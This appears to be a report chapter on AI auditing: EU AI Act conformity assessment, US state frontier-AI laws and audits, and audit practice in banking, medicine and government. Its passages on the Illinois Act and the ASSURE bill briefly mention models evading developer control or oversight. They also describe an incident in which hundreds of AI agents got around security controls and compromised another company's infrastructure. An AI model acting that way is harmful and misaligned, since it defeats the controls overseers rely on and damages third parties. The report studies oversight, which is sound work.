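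### Signing, marking and registering

After a successful assessment, the developer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements, and must keep it for ten years. By signing, the developer takes legal responsibility for that claim, even under internal control, where nobody else has checked it.

The developer then affixes the CE mark, which for software can be a digital mark that users can easily find in the interface. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark. The stadium system would therefore carry a number. The CE mark on the CV tool would appear without one, and would not be evidence to an employer that an outside body had approved the tool.

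Finally, the developer registers itself and the system in the EU database. The CV tool's entry is public. Biometric systems for law enforcement or border control go into a restricted section, but this exception would not cover a stadium operator. Product-related systems in Annex I do not need this registration unless Annex III also covers them. The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

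### Should developers assess their own systems?

Recital 125 of the Act justifies limiting outside assessment at first on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but less with the different kinds of risk that AI poses. This worry is reasonable, because a body that is good at testing pressure vessels may not know much about why a CV tool prefers one applicant to another.

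Internal control is also cheaper and quicker, and it leaves the work with the people who know the system best. The developer still has to produce a file that an authority can demand later, and risks a fine if the declaration is false. Article 43(6) also lets the Commission extend the notified-body route to the other headings in Annex III without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

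However, the company that profits from the launch decides whether the system is high-risk, what error rate is acceptable, and whether it has met its own target. In Bovens's terms, the company is an actor with no forum to answer to before the sale. After the sale, supervision depends on someone noticing a problem. People notice when a lift stops between floors, but an applicant whom the CV tool ranked 400th will usually just get a rejection and cannot compare it with anyone else's.

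The weakness of internal control would matter less if authorities routinely asked for files and tested a sample of systems, but many member states had not named their authorities by mid-2026. Self-assessment looks defensible as a temporary answer to the lack of qualified assessors, but much less so as a judgement that hiring, credit and education need less outside scrutiny than face recognition. The Commission will need evidence from inspections to decide whether to extend outside assessment to more systems, and should probably start collecting that evidence as soon as the duties apply.

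### How many notified bodies are there?

A testing company becomes a notified body only after a national notifying authority verifies and designates it, then informs the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only these bodies may perform the assessment. Each designation covers particular kinds of system, and the Digital Omnibus introduced a list of codes for them. A body assessing the stadium system would presumably need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for AI that processes images and video.

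Member states had probably designated very few bodies under the Act by late 2026, and possibly none, but the exact number is unclear. The testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and described itself as the first. But accreditation recognizes competence, and DEKRA would still need to be designated before it could issue certificates under the Act.

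Many member states were also late in appointing their national authorities. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both required authorities, twelve had partly done so and six had named none, according to a tally by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act. Germany's market surveillance authority, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), took up its role on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

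The bottleneck may be worst for medical devices, because many of them already need a notified body. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, had warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB later estimated that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. Its members have a commercial interest in quick designation, but the delays in the member states support the complaint.

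Under the Digital Omnibus, bodies that already work under a product law can submit a single application for both designations where that law provides for one. They can also assess AI in those products before they have the new designation, if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examine how the choice of procedure changes the requirements an assessing body must meet, and find regulatory blind spots.

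According to its recital, this concession lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the article itself requires these bodies to apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. The duties for products do not begin until six months after that deadline, so the concession mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment.

### The delay and the objections to it

Before the Digital Omnibus, the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because the standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment procedures. It said these problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the likely rise in costs did not justify keeping the original date. The draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk had also appeared less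 than three months before the August 2026 date.

The case for delay is strong for the stadium system, because the law would have required a certificate that perhaps nobody in Europe could issue. Its developer might have been unable to sell even an excellent product. The case is weaker for the CV tool, which needs no notified body. Its developer could have written the documentation, tested for bias and signed the declaration in August 2026 without harmonised standards, though at greater expense and with less certainty that an authority would agree the tool complied.

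Team-NB objects that the delay is too short. Legislators let almost two years pass largely unused, then gave products only one extra year. In the time left, member states have to designate the notified bodies, which then have to assess the devices. Others want the law to apply sooner. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

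The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If the developer lawfully sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay means that systems launched during an extra sixteen months can qualify for this exemption. Many of them will lose it when their developers change the design significantly, but a developer that wants to avoid the assessment now has a reason to leave an old model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

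## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. People can use the largest general-purpose models for almost anything, so lawmakers have put separate duties on the companies that train them, mainly to prevent disasters. California and New York make these companies publish their safety plans. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to also require a yearly outside audit.

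### Disclosure without an audit

California's 2025 law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and notify the state of critical safety incidents. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill's author presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Large developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

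New York's RAISE Act, as later amended, works in much the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as one template with nearly the same definitions and thresholds. The main difference is the audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to another firm, Latham & Watkins. (Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the standards for AI auditors.)

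A developer that breaks a published promise can face a penalty under SB 53, but someone has to discover the violation first. If a company promises to test each model for four weeks but tests the latest one for only one week, mostly its own employees will know. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but if the state depends on them, it will learn only about violations that someone is willing to risk their career to report.

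### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), also known as SB 315, passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. (Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but the Daily Herald reported that Pritzker signed on a Monday, which was the 6th.)

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on later training has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which is above the threshold.

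A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need an audit. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model but no customers would be exempt, unless it had a parent company with revenue above the threshold.

The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

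- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An Illinois audit will therefore tell a reader nothing about bias, or about bad medical advice that harms one patient at a time.

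### The framework the developer publishes

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten matters. The most important are probably its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes if a model does, and the review it carries out before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Others include security for unreleased models, incident response, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

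The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

Two duties make the framework easier to check. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

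### What the auditor has to judge

The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act does not set up a licence or a list of approved firms, so the developer initially decides whether a candidate is competent.

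The auditor then writes a report that contains:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework and the related duties;
- each material deviation, with an explanation and the rationale for it, and any recommendations on how to improve compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real authority;
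- the methods the auditor used and the kind of information it reviewed;
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest, and the procedures for managing such conflicts.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

The Act does not define substantial compliance. If a developer released six models in a year and published the risk summary for one of them three weeks late, most auditors would probably record a deviation but still find substantial compliance. They might well disagree if that summary covered the only model that had crossed a danger threshold.

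The required level of assurance is also unclear, because the Act specifies only "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Readers will have to judge how thorough an audit was from the auditor's description of its methods.

The audit required by Section 10 also excludes the duty in Section 15 to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor would examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that. But a developer could fail to report an incident and still receive a favourable opinion.

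### Who sees the report, and what a violation costs

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a high-level summary of the findings, and send a copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

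The state receives the redacted copy of the report, and the redactions still apply if officials ask for access. The auditor, whom the developer has chosen, may therefore be the only outsider with a clear right to see everything. Both the state and the auditor are forums in Bovens's terms, but only the state can impose consequences, and it has less information than the auditor.

The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed" plus five years. If the phrase means the audited model, a developer that withdrew it in June 2031 could destroy the report in June 2036. If it means any frontier model, a developer that always has one deployed must keep every report indefinitely.

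The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Violations include failing to get the audit, publish a required document, or comply with the developer's own framework. For a company with annual revenue of just over $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue.

### A first audit cycle

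The table follows an imaginary developer that already has a model above the compute threshold and revenue well above $500 million.

| Date | Event | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect, and the developer needs a disclosure statement on file that identifies its owners and contacts | The Act |
| May 2027 | The developer releases a new model, with a transparency report | The developer, though the report is due no later than the release |
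| November 2027 | The developer signs a contract with an auditor | The developer |
| 1 January 2028 | The framework must be published and in use, and the duty to retain an auditor begins | The Act |
| September to November 2028 | The auditor examines the developer's conduct from January to August | The contract |
| 1 December 2028 | The developer receives the report | The auditor |
| 31 December 2028 | Last day to publish the report and send it to the state | The Act, 30 days after receipt |

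The Act requires the developer to retain an auditor each year, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30-day period begins only when the report arrives. The Attorney General could argue that an annual audit implies an annual report, but a slow auditor might still delay the first public results until 2029.

Starting too early would be worse, because the duties to have a framework and to be audited begin on the same day. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine and could do little more than check that the documents exist.

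A developer that qualifies later gets 90 extra days to retain an auditor. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, for example, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty would start on 1 April. It would still need its framework in January, because the framework requirement has no grace period.

### Criteria the developer writes for itself

The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that the developer writes most of the criteria. For example, two companies might be preparing to release similar models. One company's framework commits it to four weeks of tests by outside biologists, and to delaying release if the model helps novices plan a biological attack much better than a search engine does. The other's commits it to assess biological risk "by methods appropriate to the model" and to apply "proportionate" safeguards.

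Under pressure from a rival, the first company cuts its tests to three weeks. The second has two employees test its model for an afternoon. The first company's auditor has to report a material deviation, and the company may owe up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The second company's auditor may find nothing to report. Somebody who compared the two audits would conclude that the second company was safer, even though it tested its model less carefully.

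The penalty also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise promise and the Act sets no minimum for how strict the promises must be. A developer that had voluntarily published a strict framework might weaken it before 2028, and would have to publish a justification only if the duty to do so already applied.

Legislators had some reason to leave the criteria to developers. Specialists do not agree on how much help with a weapon is too much, or which tests measure it reliably, and a number written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by the first audit. Developers also know their models best. Publication lets outside researchers compare the frameworks. The audit improves on SB 53 by making it harder for a company to publish strict rules and quietly ignore them, but this benefit depends on the company having strict rules.

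Parts of the Act let an auditor go further. The framework has to cover all ten matters, so one that neither gave thresholds nor explained how the developer sets them would presumably fail. The assessment of internal controls could show that the head of safety has no power to stop a release. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If the second company announced that it had "thoroughly tested" its model, its auditor would have grounds to ask about the afternoon it spent on testing.

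None of this requires the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. The recommendations the Act calls for concern compliance with Section 10, so an auditor could say nothing about a bad threshold without breaching any duty. A conscientious auditor could still list the commitments that were too vague to test. Lam and colleagues' rule that criteria should permit an unambiguous opinion would justify such a list, and customers and journalists would learn more from it than from the words "substantially complied".

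### Outside tests under the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

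Developers that sign this chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

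The outsiders under the EU code test the model, whereas the Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance. In the earlier example, the biologists the code calls for might find that the second company's model gives dangerous help, whatever its framework says about "appropriate" methods. They would be less likely to find that the company had ignored its own procedure for approving the release.

The code also requires developers to assess their own frameworks regularly, and it separates adequacy (whether the framework is good enough for the risks) from adherence (whether the company followed it). The Illinois auditor mostly checks adherence. In Europe the developer judges both, but it gives the assessment to the Commission's AI Office, which can question it. This at least lets an official body examine adequacy, though it depends on the AI Office having enough staff who can challenge a company's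 technical claims.

### The White House accord

Companies have also promised audits that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports.

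Trump called the safety accord between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no enforcement mechanism. The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by the same date. The schedule sets no date for finishing an audit.

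On this schedule, the companies hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will presumably apply. An auditor could use the month to criticise a draft, which might produce better standards, but it would later have to judge a company against rules it had helped write. The standards are also internal, so they have the same problem as the Illinois frameworks, and the companies have no legal duty to comply with them.

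The accord at least covers whether the controls work. An auditor could test this by letting a model try to get past the monitoring. Companies could use the same auditor for the accord and the Illinois audit if the auditor met Illinois's independence rules and also judged compliance with Section 10. The Act lets companies comply through federal rules, but only if those rules require substantially equivalent audits, and a voluntary accord probably doesn't count.

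### The Assure Act

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to replace much of SB 53's reliance on disclosure. As an example of what went wrong under SB 53, her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it was unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, a lawyer described the attack as an incident in which hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. Illinois may have the same difficulty, because its Act counts a loss of control on its own as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

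The bill would make developers assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, so these companies could no longer choose their own. The California Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about it.

A developer would count as "large" if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so the bill would cover a laboratory that had a dangerous model but no customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the compute threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, provided that legislators fix some technical issues, and reports that the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor. The bill may change a good deal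 before it passes, if it passes at all, and a draft federal law could override parts of it.

State-assigned evaluators would remove the developer's influence over who audits it, but they would still need criteria. If California wants them to judge whether a model is safe enough, someone other than the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the evaluators will be more independent but will still only check whether the developer keeps the promises in its own framework.

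## Adapting audits to banking, medicine and government

Most of the AI systems that auditors examine are far below the Illinois threshold. They score loan applicants, read medical scans and check benefit claims. Banking, medicine and government had ways of reviewing such decisions long before AI. Banks employ people to test their models, medical regulators review products before sale, and national audit offices report to parliament on how agencies work. An audit framework meant for all three sectors has to fit around these arrangements.

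### Banking: validators inside the bank

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve explained as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the right incentives, and a junior analyst whom the head of lending can ignore lacks influence.

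SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and describes three components of validation. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each borrower's chance of default:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. Validators might ask whether a model built on loans from years of low unemployment will work in a recession.
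- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with events. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 290 borrowers defaulted, validators would look for a cause. It could be a fault in the model, or a factory closure that hit hundreds of borrowers at once.
- Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and markets change.

Outcomes analysis is incomplete in lending because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A model that turns away good borrowers from one neighbourhood may cost the bank very little, so it could pass validation and still break fair-lending law. Fair-lending compliance therefore needs a separate check.

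SR 26-2 is lenient for supervisory guidance. The agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it, with suitable limits or closer monitoring. The agencies judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the organisation chart. Most importantly, they promise not to criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

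An auditor therefore can't fail a bank against SR 26-2 alone. The bank's own policy contains the usable criteria, such as how far defaults may exceed predictions before someone has to rebuild the model. As with the Illinois frameworks, the problem is that the auditee writes the rules. But bank examiners are in a stronger position than the Illinois auditor, because the bank does not choose them and their agency can impose consequences.

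### The gap for generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a statistical model that scores a loan application, but not a language model that reads the applicant's bank statements and drafts the decision. For the language model, the agencies refer banks to their own general risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest cases themselves.

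Supervisors started to fill the gap within months. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that they had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks.

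The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. It calls AI "super intelligence", as an executive order does, so the term in its title includes ordinary chatbots. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners can use the components to add AI-specific questions to their normal work, and banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI.

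The OCC's most useful idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 excludes most rules-based software from its definition of a model, so a bank that relied on that guidance alone might never validate the payment agent.

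The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of human control in the framework. A person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. If an agent makes 10,000 payments an hour, an examiner would want to know which payments one person on the loop could realistically stop.

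But the OCC framework creates no enforceable requirements either, and most of its components describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Under Lam and colleagues' test, that wording is too loose to support an unambiguous audit opinion. At the end of 2026, US bank examiners had much better questions to ask about generative AI than they had in April, but they still had no national standard for deciding which answers were wrong.

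### Medicine: evidence before sale

Medical regulators want evidence before anyone sells a product, mainly because a hospital can't make up for a missed heart attack the way a bank can absorb some bad loans, by charging other borrowers more interest.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for authorizing medical devices, including software. Under the 510(k) route, which most AI devices have used, the developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. A hospital considering a device advertised as "FDA-cleared" should find out which route the developer took, because a 510(k) clearance may be based on a comparison with an older product, without a trial in patients.

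The first autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, IDx-DR, had stronger evidence. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's results with specialists' readings of more detailed images. They set targets in advance of detecting more than 85 percent of people with the disease and correctly clearing more than 82.5 percent of those without it. The system achieved 87.2 and 90.7 percent among the 819 people they could analyse. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2018.

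An auditor could check these figures against each target without arguing about what "accurate" means, which was impossible in the dispute over COMPAS. But the trial did not measure whether fewer patients went blind, which also depends on whether the people the system flags get an appointment with an eye specialist.

In Europe, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment has needed a certificate from a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation. The developer has to carry out a clinical evaluation. For the triage tool, this would show that vital signs and nurses' notes predict urgency, that the software processes them correctly, and that its rankings are good enough for the patients it is meant for. The developer continues to collect clinical evidence after sale.

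### What a hospital can find out for itself

Regulators mostly see evidence from the developer's patients, who may differ from a hospital's own. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of a sepsis warning model from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. Hospitals were widely using the model without FDA clearance. The researchers ran it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and checked its warnings against which patients developed sepsis.

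Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. The result was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5 and Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At one alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays and still missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were for patients with sepsis, or about one in eight.

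One hospital system's result shows that a hospital can learn something decisive from records it already has, though the result can't show how the model performed everywhere. The hospital with the triage tool could run it for a few months with the rankings hidden from the nurses, then compare the rankings with what happened to the patients.

Small numbers also limit this kind of check, as they did the monthly figures for patients over 75. For a tool that just meets the 95 percent target, combining six months of those figures would cut the margin of error from roughly 5 or 6 percentage points to about 2. A small hospital may need to pool its results with other hospitals, which is only possible if they all record the tool's version and define "needed intensive care" in the same way.

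### Government: assessments before use

People can't switch tax authorities as they can sometimes switch banks or hospitals. A wrong government decision can also deprive someone of income or liberty, so the legality of a government system matters as well as its accuracy.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Staff answer a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. Their answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

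| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Little or none, brief | None required | The system can make it | No special approval |
| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one source | The system can make it | No special approval |
| III | 51 to 75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one source | A human must make it | The department's deputy head |
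| IV | 76 to 100% | Very high, irreversible | Normally at least two sources | A human must make it | The Treasury Board |

Reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a nonprofit or a contractor. Departments must also provide fuller explanations, more staff training and better contingency plans at the higher levels.

The questionnaire adds points for risk and gives credit for safeguards. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available credit gets a 15 percent reduction in its risk score. A system with a risk score of 55 percent would drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. This rewards careful preparation, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate their safeguards. Departments have to publish the results, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

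The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, also produces a score, but gives departments more discretion over what to do with it. A team works through questions in nine categories, from finance and security to fairness and people's ability to contest a decision. The team rates the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. It then compares the risk with the organisation's risk appetite and decides whether to avoid, limit, transfer or accept it.

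Multiplying likelihood by severity can give a catastrophic risk the same score as a negligible one. A "rare" risk has a probability of up to 5 percent, so a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a negligible problem that is almost certain to happen (5 × 1 = 5). Teams can adjust the weights, and a sensible team would treat every catastrophic risk separately, whatever its score. An auditor should read the individual ratings and the reasons for them before looking at the summary dashboard.

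In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) also point out that the toolkit recommends testing by people outside the project team and logs that make the system auditable, but does not specify how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves.

Australia concentrates on making a later audit possible. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", so that an auditor can trace decisions and changes from the original requirements to the effects in use. Agencies must also keep checking their data and models, including for bias, false output and deliberate tampering with the training data.

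The guidance on logs is specific enough for an agency to copy. The agency can record each change to a system, who made it, on what authority and why, along with the version number. If a benefits system starts rejecting twice as many claims in May, an auditor could then find the change made in April. The guidance is weak because the auditability criterion is compulsory, but the measures listed under it, including these log entries and auditor independence, are only things that compliance "may include".

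### What the Dutch audits found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and reports to parliament, has gone further than most audit offices in checking real systems. In its first study of government algorithms, it found that they could be analysed and were not black boxes. It then published an audit framework with five perspectives (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, list these as governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. They consider the framework very detailed, but would separate bias from the other questions about models and data, and note that it does not deal with human rights in general.

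The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed nine algorithms in use at nine organisations against the framework's basic requirements. The auditors looked for systems with large effects on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included different policy areas and both simple and complex algorithms.

Three passed. They match traffic fines to vehicle registrations, check benefit payments, and decide whether drivers are medically fit. Three others, used for housing benefit, state pensions and COVID-19 business support, had inadequate IT controls. The last three failed on several counts:

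- The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.
- The identity data office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.
- The migration directorate had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office had done the same.

The auditors deliberately chose risky systems, so six failures out of nine do not mean that two thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. The kind of failure is more informative than the failure rate. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data, a problem any competent IT auditor could find without knowing machine learning.

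The Netherlands Court of Audit published its report and sent it to both houses of parliament. The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings, but the court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Like the audit offices Bovens described, the court must leave any consequences to others. It also warned that switching an algorithm off carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

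The probation service was not one of the nine organisations, and its reoffending algorithm, OxRec, had a worse fault. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that justice inspectors found the service had swapped its formulas for suspects and convicted people since 2018. The service had also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left serious psychological problems out of the calculation. Judges used the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release.

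The inspectors calculated in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the swap led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of the recommendations. Most of these errors underestimated the risk that people would reoffend. The service has stopped using the algorithm. An auditor working through a dozen cases by hand with the correct formulas would probably have found the swap in an afternoon, but a reviewer who read only the policies could easily have missed it for eight years.

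Audit offices can only select AI systems they know about. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. Only 5 percent were in the public algorithm register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits. The court also concluded that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. That is a reason for caution about any scheme, such as Canada's, in which agencies score their own systems.

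Australia has a similar problem at state level. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports on an audit of ten New South Wales agencies that make significant use of AI. All ten kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed.

### What the sectors can share

The table compares the usual arrangements in each sector.

| | Banking (US) | Medicine | Government |
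|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Financial loss to the bank, with unlawful refusals as a separate concern | Injury or death after a missed or wrong diagnosis | Unlawful or unfair loss of income, services or liberty |
| Auditor | Validators inside the bank, whose work supervisors examine | The FDA or a notified body, then the hospital | The agency itself, then an audit office or inspectorate |
| Criteria | The bank's own policy and limits, written under non-binding guidance | Legal standards for safety and performance, with targets for each product | Administrative and equality law, and a framework of basic requirements |
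| Evidence | Predictions compared with defaults and losses | Clinical studies and local patient records | Documents, logs, access records and recalculated cases |
| Timing | Normally before first use, then during use | Before sale, before local use and after sale (the FDA can approve some planned updates in advance) | Self-assessment before launch, with an outside audit often years later |
| Who sees the result | Managers and supervisors, as examination reports are confidential | The regulator sees the full file, and the public may see a summary | Parliament and usually the public |

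Documentation is the easiest part of an audit to share across the three sectors. Every auditor needs to know what a system is for, who owns it, which version is running, what data went into it and how it performed in earlier tests. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models with much of this information. The Dutch and New South Wales audits suggest that government agencies should keep similar inventories before they buy anything more sophisticated.

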